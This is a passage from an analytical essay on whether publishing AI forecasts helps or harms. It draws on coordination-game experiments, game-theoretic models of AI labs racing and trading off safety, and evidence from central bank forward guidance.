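On Morris and Shin's welfare measure, which counts only closeness to θ, a forecast is worse than no forecast only when readers give it a weight of more than 2α/(α+β), twice the weight it merits.

If a forecast merits weight m, level-2 readers give it m + rm(1−m), which is always less than 2m. Cornand and Heinemann prove the stronger result that a more precise public signal always raises welfare at level 2. In the earlier worked example, with r = 3/4 and α/β = 1/8, the forecast lowered welfare from −1 to −1.33. With level-2 readers, the same forecast would raise welfare to −0.94, and with level-3 readers it would lower it slightly, to −1.03.

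People in real groups weigh the hints differently. At r = 3/4, one player in eight put practically all the weight on the public hint, while about one in five behaved like level 1. Cornand and Heinemann simulated welfare with the mixtures of players they had observed and found that more precise public information always helped. But that result depends heavily on players whose weights fit none of the levels. When those players were excluded, more precise public information lowered welfare in some cases with r above 3/4 and private information more than 20 times as precise as public.

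In James and Lawler's model, where the policymaker can also act directly, secrecy remains the best policy even with level-2 players. Better private information can also do harm if agreement has social value. In Cornand and Heinemann's simulations, more precise private signals could leave level-2 players with r above 0.6 worse off, because the players gave those signals too much weight to agree with one another.

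### When the public signal is the noisier one

In Cornand and Heinemann's experiment, the public and private signals were equally precise. A public signal is worse than none only if people give it more than twice the weight its precision warrants. Here the warranted weight was one half, so people would have had to give the public signal a weight above one, which is impossible. The paper's reassuring conclusion about noisy forecasts is therefore a prediction of the level-2 model, and the experiment did not test it by observing people use a noisy forecast.

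*Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2012) varied the precision of the public and private hints. The experiment put 126 students into 18 groups of seven, with a strong coordination motive of r = 0.85. The payoff was 400 − 1.5(a_i − θ)² − 8.5(a_i − ā)², where ā is the average choice of the other six. In twelve groups, the two hints were equally precise. Theory predicted that students in these groups would give the public hint a weight of 0.87, but they gave it 0.68.

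In the other six groups, the public hint could be off by up to 15 instead of 10, and the starting payoff was 450. The weight students put on it was 0.74, not significantly different from before, though it should have fallen. Baeriswyl and Cornand predicted 0.82 using the widths of the error ranges. Using variances, as in the Morris–Shin formula, gives 0.75, almost exactly the weight observed.

By the same calculation, the noisier public hint should have received a weight of only 0.31, but the students gave it more than twice that on average. A student using the average weight would have an expected squared distance from θ of about 44, compared with 33 for one who used only the private hint. The public hint therefore did harm on Morris and Shin's measure. The students had no incentive to avoid this, because their payoff rewarded agreement and the shared hint helped them agree.

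Dale and Morgan, in *Experiments on the Social Value of Public Information* (2012), also found that people put inefficiently high weight on a public signal of low accuracy. Part of the reason may be unrelated to coordination. Cornand and Heinemann describe a later experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand in which subjects also stated their own estimates of θ. Those estimates gave too much weight to the less precise signal. When the public signal is the noisier one, this bias increases its weight while shallow reasoning reduces it, and the two effects can cancel out. This weakens the argument that shallow reasoning makes noisy forecasts safe.

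### Telling fewer people, or telling everyone less clearly

A publisher worried about overreaction can limit the audience. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that public information should always be as precise as possible but should sometimes reach only some people. People who don't see the forecast can't react to it, and those who do have less reason to expect others to follow it. In the Morris–Shin model, the best share of the audience to inform is (α+β)/(3rβ), or everyone if that exceeds one.

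In the worked example, average welfare is highest when half the readers see the forecast. It is then −0.96, slightly better than when nobody sees it. Limiting the forecast to some readers can help even when it is as good as private information, a case that Svensson's objection to the original result does not cover. For example, with α = β = 1 and r = 3/4, the best share to inform is eight-ninths, though the gain is tiny. If readers stop at level 2, the best share in the worked example rises to 87%, and welfare is almost the same as when everyone sees the forecast.

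The other remedy is to tell everyone, but ambiguously, so that each reader takes away a slightly different message. Central bankers' vague speeches are the usual example. Everyone shares the error in a noisy number, but each reader makes a private error in interpreting an ambiguous statement, so the statement is a poorer guide to what others will do. Baeriswyl and Cornand show that, in theory, for any restriction on the audience, some amount of ambiguity gives the same average weight and the same welfare.

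They tested both remedies on the same 126 students. In one treatment, only five of the seven members of each group saw the public hint. In another, all seven saw it, but each saw a version with an extra random error. The table shows the average weight that all seven members put on the public hint in the twelve groups where the hints were equally precise.

| Who saw the public hint | Weight predicted | Weight observed |
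|---|---|---|
| All seven, clearly | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Five of seven, clearly | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| All seven, with private errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both remedies worked about equally well in these groups, but ambiguity did slightly better in the six groups with a noisier public hint. In the published version, which has the same title, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014) conclude that both remedies reduce overreaction, though by less than theory predicts. The students had overreacted less than predicted to begin with, which left less overreaction to reduce.

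Restricting the audience did not work the way the theory describes. The five informed players should have cut their weight on the public hint from 0.87 to 0.70, knowing that two others had not seen it. Their actual weight was 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 they used when everyone was informed. The average fell only because the other two had no public hint to react to. Ambiguity changed how people behaved, but perhaps not through careful reasoning. The most common choice was exactly halfway between the two hints, even in groups where the theory called for less weight on the public one.

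Average earnings fell under both remedies, as Baeriswyl and Cornand expected, because the payoff rewarded agreement. The experiment shows that the remedies change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they make people better off. In the twelve groups, players who missed the hint lost 75 points a round on average, while informed players gained 270. Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer ambiguity, partly because it is fairer and partly because the press would soon pass on anything important. They concede that it is hard to be ambiguous about a number, though a publisher could widen the range around it.

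### From students to AI labs

AI labs may rely on public information more or less than these students did. A lab has analysts, far more at stake and years of experience with particular rivals, so it may reason well past level 2, which would make it rely more on public information. In Strasbourg, students who had already played the pure coordination game initially relied more on the public hint at r = 1/2 than students who hadn't. But the students chose simultaneously and couldn't talk. A lab can often see what a rival has released, or ask, so it has less need for a published forecast to guess what the rival will do.

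Averages also matter less when there are only a few players. The mean weight across hundreds of students is a poor guide to any one student's, and one leading lab that takes a forecast at face value could set the pace for the rest.

The students knew r from their payoff formula, whereas labs partly choose how much to care about their rivals. Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, made that choice part of the game and found that behaviour fitted the theory except when private information was much more precise than public information. A leading lab may be in that position when it reads an outsider's forecast of its own progress.

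The neglect of precision seems the finding most likely to carry over to AI forecasts. The students knew exactly how far off each hint could be and still failed to discount the less precise one. Readers of AI forecasts rarely have such clear error ranges. Technical staff at AI labs may do better than students, but it would be unwise to assume that legislators and investors will.

The remedies would also work differently. Verbal risk ratings such as "low" already have some of the ambiguity that Baeriswyl and Cornand favour, since each reader can attach a different probability to the word. This ambiguity may reduce overreaction, but it also makes the publisher harder to hold to account. Sharing a forecast with only some labs would give them an advantage over the others, and with so few labs, the excluded ones would probably find out. An agency could avoid favouring any lab by keeping the forecast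 among officials, as with confidential filings, but then the labs would have to coordinate without it.

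## A model of rival labs that can see each other's progress

A forecast can do harm even when every reader gives it the right weight, because competing labs may learn from it how far ahead or behind they are. A lab that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety work and move faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* and concluded, to their surprise, that a race tends to become more dangerous as the competitors learn more about each other's abilities and their own.

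### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1−s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

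Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1−e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is small, a team can overcome almost any difference in skill by dropping its precautions.

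Suppose there are two teams, both know everything, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1−e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1−e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

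With Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6. The follower would then have to drop to 0.3 to win, which is no better than the 0.3 it expects from losing. If the leader tried 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would expect from losing.

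### How knowledge changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
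| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs that test their own models every few months can't return to that state, so only the last two columns are relevant to publishing forecasts.

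When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk because they are unlikely to win and so have little to lose by being careless. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races, which become rare more slowly. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 at e = 1 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter when teams know only their own capability, but only to about half when they know everyone's.

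The table also contains an exception to the paper's main finding. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, letting the teams see each other's progress lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The number of teams matters too. With five teams and e = 1, the risk at μ = 2 is about 67% whether or not they can see each other's progress. At μ = 4, openness again raises the risk, from 33% to 45%.

### When luck plays a part

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. The competitors in their model are states, and a state's chance of winning is

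1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches the 2013 model.

Revealing capabilities now has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In a simulation with enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6, because the first effect is stronger, and riskier when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%, so openness can reduce risk even when a large lead is nearly decisive. Above 6, openness may add little risk. For the same enmity and μ, the 2013 formulas, which describe the extreme case without luck, give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

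Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody knew how much an extra year's effort would help. By 1942 the American government could accurately forecast how much longer the bomb would take, and it spent far more to finish sooner. If AI follows the same course, publishing comparisons of labs' progress becomes more dangerous as the labs get closer to their goal.

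A forecast may also make labs believe the race is more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk. A well-founded forecast could affect labs' choices in the same way, since a lab that correctly believes the end of the race is close also has more to gain from a small lead.

### Watching a rival slow down

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. Real labs could see a rival slow down and do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, both firms can keep to the pace of safety research, because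 each knows that going faster would lead the other to race.

That threat is weaker if a breach stays hidden. In one version of the model, firms see each other's systems only on release, so a firm can race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it gains. Restraint can survive a longer delay when the disaster rate is higher. With the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations and a constant disaster rate, the longest such delay is 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Below a rate of 0.5, no amount of openness can sustain restraint, and from 1 upwards restraint can survive any delay.

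Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. The useful information here is prompt news of what a rival is doing, which a yearly forecast of AI's arrival doesn't provide.

But faster news can make firms less willing to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, each suspecting that its rival may be one that never stops. When news is slow, a firm loses a lot by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may be willing to stop at the same moment. When news is somewhat faster, a firm loses little by waiting, so both wait and neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

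In the paper's numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news takes, on average, less than 0.56 or more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, but not if it takes between the two. By the same formulas, this middle range disappears once each firm puts that chance above about 12%. With these numbers, the objection to transparency applies only to labs with almost no trust in each other. Leading labs may trust each other more than that. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

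### News about position and news about danger

A forecast can tell a lab how far ahead or behind it is, and it can tell every lab how dangerous the technology is. In the two-team race, news about position changes Δ. To represent news about shared danger, suppose both teams learn that a disaster would be worth −d to them instead of 0. Repeating the earlier calculation, the leader can now afford

s = Δ(1+d)/e

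up to a maximum of 1. Start with Δ = 0.3, e = 1 and d = 0, so that safety is 0.3. If a report convinces both teams that a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good (d = 1), safety rises to 0.6. If it reveals instead that the follower is only 0.15 behind, safety falls to 0.15. A report with both findings leaves safety at 0.3, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that the labs had ignored it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same direction of effect in their more general model, where races become weakly safer as the average cost of a disaster rises.

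This is an argument for publishing evidence of danger while saying less about who is ahead. That is hard to do, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable.

News of danger may also fail to make labs more careful. Risk that remains whatever precautions a team takes lowers the value of winning and of losing in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the leader's choice of safety. Fudenberg and Koh describe a worse possibility, in which the technology already built keeps creating risk after everyone stops development. Suppose firms discount the future at 10% a year and each year of development adds two percentage points to the annual risk of disaster. If the existing risk is 2% a year, a firm stops once another year's development would raise its profits by less than about 17%. If the existing risk is 10%, it continues until the gain is below 10%, because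 it has less expected future profit to lose. Greater danger favours restraint only if stopping can still reduce that danger. This is the case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where existing systems also stay dangerous during a pause but safety research can catch up.

The effect of news about position is uncertain too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a country that is behind and not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true when the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This conflicts with the formula Δ/e, in which a wider gap always lowers risk.

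Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested both influences on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but could lose them their winnings. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often participants chose unsafe development. They chose it more often after their opponent had, and more often when they were behind.

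That looks like weak evidence that position matters more than danger. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test shared danger. The analysis of position was exploratory, and its main estimate was statistically significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Still, the result casts some doubt on the benefit that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect from openness, which depends on laggards giving up. Gaps in the experiment grew by only half a step a round, so many players who were behind could still hope to catch up.

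Labs could also publish what they would do if they won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to show it would not use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. If the rival believes this, enmity falls. In the two-team race, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain.

### How far the assumptions fit AI labs

The 2013 model has one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in reality several AI labs sell competing systems and any of them could have an accident during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, risk rises regardless of what the competitors know about each other, because each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and the loser tends to be more careless. The harm from openness probably also depends on the race having an outright winner.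 In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, nobody wins outright, firms earn profits throughout, and seeing each other's progress helps them hold back.

The trade-off between speed and safety is also less rigid than in the models. In the 2013 race, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide a budget between the two. In their model, giving every firm more money always brings human-level AI sooner but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the speed of safety learning as fixed but proposes an extension in which competitors can invest in faster learning, with diminishing returns. If a lab can make its AI safer without falling behind, news of a close rival gives it less reason to cut corners. Publishing safety methods could help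 by making precautions easier for everyone to take. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous one. When the rewards for leading are high, whether this prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

The 2013 and 2023 models also take the amount of openness as given, but labs choose how open to be, and competition affects that choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, the most secretive periods could also be the most dangerous, even if secrecy did not contribute to the danger.

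Competitors may also disclose false information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the United States was far behind, but the country responded by building missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. A less comfortable possibility is that a country that fears its rival enough will race however far behind it thinks it is.

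## Forward guidance at six central banks, 2000 to 2016

AI labs have published forecasts for only a few years, so there is little record of how readers respond to them. Central banks have issued statements about their own future conduct, called forward guidance, since at least the 1990s, and bond prices show how traders responded. Forward guidance became common after the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks had cut their short-term interest rates nearly to zero and could hardly cut further. But long-term borrowing costs depend on where people expect short-term rates to go, so a bank could still make borrowing cheaper by persuading people that its rate would stay low.

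### Three forms of guidance

*Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) sorts forward guidance by the information it gives about timing. Open-ended guidance includes neither a date nor a condition. For example, from July 2013 to January 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB) said it expected its rates "to remain at present or lower levels for an extended period of time".

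Other guidance gives a date. In April 2009, the Bank of Canada announced that its rate "can be expected to remain at its current level" until the end of June 2010, "conditional on the outlook for inflation" (quoted in Sutherland, 2026, *Extraordinary Forward Guidance in Canada During the Pandemic*).

A bank can also tie its guidance to an economic condition. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected an interest rate near zero to be appropriate "at least as long as the unemployment rate remains above" 6.5%, provided that projected inflation stayed close to the Fed's goal.

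The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) compares open-ended guidance, guidance tied to a date and guidance tied to an economic condition. Open-ended guidance leaves a bank free to react to events but tells people little they didn't already know. A date is easy to understand but doesn't show what the bank would do if the economy changed, and people who don't realise that the date depends on the economic outlook may think the bank has broken its word when it moves the date. The Bank of England chose a condition based on unemployment, which shows how the bank will react but requires people to know the current unemployment rate and guess where it is heading.

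In a survey cited by Ehrmann and colleagues, academic economists preferred guidance tied to economic conditions by a large margin, while the heads of central banks preferred open-ended guidance. Both groups liked guidance tied to dates least.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected its interest rate to stay exceptionally low until at least late 2014. This could have been either a forecast that the economy would stay weak for nearly three more years or a promise to keep the rate low even if the economy recovered sooner. Households had a reason to save if they took it as a forecast, but a reason to spend if they believed it was a promise.

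*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) named the two readings. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of what the bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance is a commitment, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The paper uses public evidence to judge which kind "late 2014" was, even though Charles Evans regularly attended the meetings where the Federal Reserve agreed its statements.

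Odyssean guidance is hard to make believable because only the central bank's reputation holds it to its promise. A promise in 2012 of low rates in 2014 encourages spending right away. By 2014 the bank has already had that benefit, and if the economy is booming it will want to raise rates to control inflation. If people foresee this, they won't believe the promise, and it won't encourage spending in 2012.

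Campbell and colleagues found that professional forecasters mostly treated the Federal Reserve's guidance as a forecast of the economy rather than a statement of policy. Between 1994 and 2007, when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly hinted at higher rates, forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment. Higher rates on their own should raise unemployment, so the forecasters had apparently concluded that the Federal Reserve knew something good about the economy. AI labs' statements can be read in the same two ways. When a lab says it will keep a model in-house, it may be announcing a policy or revealing that its tests went badly.

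Even a central bank's own wording does not establish whether its guidance is a commitment. Ehrmann and colleagues quote the Canadian guidance with the word "commits", which is not in the sentence Sutherland reproduces, although the Bank of Canada did call the guidance a "conditional commitment". Sutherland adds that no central bank would make a binding commitment about future policy. Banks promise to hold rates unless inflation rises too far, and some readers miss the condition.

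Guidance that resembles a commitment, known as Odyssean guidance, can still work. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* that in the first years after the crisis the Federal Reserve would have done better to follow a fixed rule than to issue the guidance it did. From late 2011, after the Fed began naming dates, the Odyssean part of its guidance seems to have strengthened the economy and moved inflation closer to target.

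### How traders and forecasters reacted

Ehrmann and colleagues compared forms of guidance at the central banks of Canada, the euro area, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used only periods when the bank's rate was at or below 1%, and their bond data ran from February 2000 to December 2016. If traders already know what a bank will do, economic news should matter less to them, so the researchers measured how strongly bond yields (the returns buyers earn) reacted to news with and without guidance.

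The news came from nine kinds of economic release, such as unemployment and inflation figures. For each release, the surprise was the published figure minus the figure the market had expected, divided by the standard deviation of such gaps. The study measured the change in the yield on two-year government bonds from an hour before the release to an hour after. German and Italian bonds represented the euro area. The sample had 4,919 observations.

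A second measure was disagreement among professional forecasters. Each month, forecasters in each economy predicted what a three-month interest rate would be three months later. The study measured disagreement as the gap between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of their predictions, which gave 669 observations.

For each form of guidance, the table shows the average without guidance plus the estimated effect of that form. Yields are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation of surprise, and disagreement is in percentage points.

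| Guidance | Reaction of yields to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.226 |
| Open-ended | 0.490 (change not significant) | 0.197 (change not significant) |
| Tied to a condition | 0.101 | 0.156 |
| Tied to a date more than 1.5 years away | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| Tied to a nearer date | 0.939 | 0.136 (change not significant) |

Guidance tied to a condition reduced the reaction of yields to news by more than three quarters, and guidance that gave a distant date reduced it by nearly as much. Open-ended guidance made no detectable difference. Guidance that gave a near date more than doubled the reaction, which is the opposite of what a central bank wants. When Ehrmann and colleagues pooled all the types, guidance appeared to have no effect, because the increases and decreases offset each other.

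Guidance tied to a distant date also cut disagreement by 0.116, or about half, and guidance tied to conditions cut it by 0.070, or about a third. The estimated fall for guidance tied to a near date was 0.090, which is larger than the fall for conditions but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The paper therefore goes too far in calling near dates ineffective at reducing disagreement.

All these movements in yields are small. Even when the guidance gave a near date, a typical surprise moved yields by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The results are better evidence of what traders learned from guidance than of economic damage.

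### How a weak statement can leave traders knowing less

Ehrmann and colleagues built a model in which traders learn from prices to explain why telling traders more could make them more sensitive to news. Each trader tries to predict the bank's future rate, θ = απ, where π is the state of the economy relative to what everyone expected and α is how strongly the bank responds to it. Guidance lowers α, and α would be zero if the bank were certain to hold its rate whatever happened.

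Each trader sees public news about π and has a private signal about it. The market price reflects the average trader's prediction, so it contains a little of each trader's private information, though each trader reads the price with some error.

Forward guidance reduces uncertainty by leaving traders less to predict. But traders who have learned more from the central bank rely relatively less on what they privately know, so less of that knowledge gets into the price and everyone learns less from the price. Traders then react more to public news. Each trader is right to use the bank's guidance but has no reason to consider that doing so makes the price less informative for others.

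The next table shows the results of the model's formulas, using the precisions from the paper's illustration. Private signals have a precision of 0.4. The public news, traders' prior knowledge of π, and their reading of the price each have a precision of 1.

| Guidance | α | Precision from the price | Precision from everything else | Variance of a trader's remaining error | Reaction to news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
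| None | 3 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| Weak | 2 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| Strong | 1 | 0.03 | 2.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In this model, weak guidance more than doubles the precision of what traders know from sources other than the price. But traders lose most of the information they used to get from the price, so their total precision falls from 0.78 to 0.66, and they react more to news. Strong guidance leaves so little to predict that losing the information in the price hardly matters. Disagreement always falls as guidance gets stronger, which fits the finding that no form of guidance raised it.

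Ehrmann and colleagues classify guidance as weak if its date is near and strong if its date is distant. They credit the underlying idea to the economists Amador and Weill, who showed in 2010 that public information can crowd private information out of prices.

This problem differs from the overreaction in the Morris–Shin model, where better-informed readers go wrong because they want to match one another. The traders here aren't trying to match anyone, and weak guidance leaves them knowing less. Evidence that AI labs weren't trying to match one another would therefore resolve Morris and Shin's worry but not this one. In both theories, a weak public statement can be worse than either a strong one or silence.

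### Doubts about the near-date result

The comparison between distant and near dates is partly a comparison between countries. Only the United States and Sweden gave dates more than a year and a half away, and most of those observations are American. In Canada and the euro area, guidance had an average of eight or nine months left to run. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that central banks changed their form of guidance too rarely for the study to fully separate the effect of the form from the effect of the country. The result for guidance tied to conditions draws on a somewhat broader set of countries, since Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all used it.

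Some of the near-date cases might also have a simpler explanation, which is that traders expected a rate rise soon. The Bank of Canada dropped its guidance in April 2010 and raised its rate in early June, a few weeks before the date it had given. Traders that spring had good reason to watch economic news closely for signs of how soon and how fast rates would rise. A two-year bond's yield also depends on rates well after a nine-month promise ends. Ehrmann and colleagues found that surprises were about as large under near dates as under distant ones, and that central banks mentioned uncertainty about as often. That makes a more turbulent economy an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether traders thought a rise was close.

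When Ehrmann and colleagues extended the data to 2018, they found that guidance with a near date did not increase the reaction to news if the central bank was also buying bonds on a large scale. In a shorter article, *How to signal the future path of interest rates?* (2019), they conclude that such purchases strengthen every form of guidance enough for it to reduce uncertainty.

Jeffrey Campbell, who co-wrote the paper on Delphic and Odyssean guidance, discusses the study in *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”* (2019). Campbell praises the international evidence and the new explanation but argues that readers should interpret the near-date result with caution. Campbell also conjectures that the price imperfections on which the explanation depends make people better off in standard economic models. If so, more sensitive bond prices would not be a sign of harm.

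### What could play the part of prices in AI

People can lose information in this way only if their scattered private knowledge normally feeds into something that others can see and learn from. No market price clearly does this for the danger from AI. An AI company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and it may rise because the company's models have become more capable, whether or not they have also become more dangerous. The price is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, since an investor who correctly predicted a global catastrophe might be unable to collect the profit.

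Suppose a hundred engineers at different labs each estimate when AI will be able to do their jobs, and a website publishes the median. If most of them first read a prominent forecast and shift their estimates towards it, the median will reflect less of what they know from their own work. A legislator who consults both the forecast and the median may think she has two independent sources, even though the median adds little to the forecast.

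Labs' behaviour can also reveal private information. When a lab delays a release, its rivals get a clue about its test results. They learn less from the delay if the lab bases its precautions on a published forecast instead of those results. Even without the forecast, a delay is less informative than a bond price, because a handful of labs cannot average out one another's errors as thousands of traders can.

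In Ehrmann and colleagues' model, if traders learn nothing from prices, stronger guidance always makes them react less to news. The objection to publishing more AI risk forecasts is therefore weak for a government agency that runs its own tests on AI models, and stronger for outsiders who judge the danger by watching what labs and other forecasters do.

### Conditions met too early or too late

Guidance tied to an economic condition did well at calming bond markets, but it requires the bank to choose a number in advance. In 2011 Evans proposed that the Federal Reserve keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. In December 2012 the Fed adopted an unemployment threshold of 6.5%. MReport, a trade publication, noted that the Fed did not project the economy to reach its targets until 2015.

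Unemployment was already down to 6.7% in February 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve again reduces bond purchases, keeps key rate near zero* (2014), but the Federal Reserve did not want to raise its rate yet. In March it removed the unemployment threshold from its guidance and said in its statement (2014) that this did not indicate "any change in the Committee's policy intentions".

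Strictly, the Federal Reserve had kept its word, because "at least as long as" ruled out raising rates while unemployment was above 6.5% but did not commit it to raising them once unemployment fell below that level. Ehrmann and colleagues report that much of the public nevertheless thought the condition had proved too simple and that the Federal Reserve had been forced to abandon it. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the new statement. ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Links Rate Outlook to Range of Data; Drops 6.5% Jobless Threshold* (2014) quotes his objection that it weakened the credibility of the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2% and "fosters policy uncertainty".

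The Bank of England had been more careful to explain what its number meant. In August 2013 it announced that it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. It called 7% a threshold at which it would reconsider the rate, not a trigger for raising it. It also listed three "knockouts" that would cancel the guidance early, such as a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and reaching 7% would take about 750,000 more jobs, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*.

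Six months later, almost half a million more people had found work. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) explained that productivity had barely improved, so growth had created far more jobs than expected. It forecast that unemployment would reach 7% by the spring. But it judged that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP, partly because many people wanted to work longer hours, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure. The Bank kept its interest rate unchanged and published new guidance. Unemployment fell below 7% that month.

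Professional forecasters seem to have understood that 7% unemployment was not a trigger for raising rates. The Bank of England's minutes for January 2014 record that forecasters in a Reuters survey had come to expect 7% sooner, but did not expect the first rate rise any sooner. Traders had come to expect the rise a few months earlier, though they may simply have been responding to a stronger economy.

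Both banks chose unemployment because people understand it and can check it, but they cared about spare capacity, which is harder to measure. A lab that ties a safeguard to a test score has the same problem, because a model may become dangerous before or after it reaches that score.

In Canada, the condition for raising rates was met too late. In July 2020 the Bank of Canada said it would keep its policy rate at the lower bound until the economy had used up its spare capacity, which it later projected would not happen until 2023. It moved that date earlier twice as the economy recovered, but inflation still reached 4.8% in December 2021, against a target of 2%. The bank ended the guidance in January 2022 and raised its rate in March, and inflation peaked at 8.1% in June. Sutherland thinks the guidance balanced the risks relatively well but says the bank may have relied too much on one estimate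 of spare capacity. The ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people was back at its 2019 average by July 2021, and the bank might have ended the guidance sooner if it had given more weight to such figures.

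## Two central banks that gave up forward guidance

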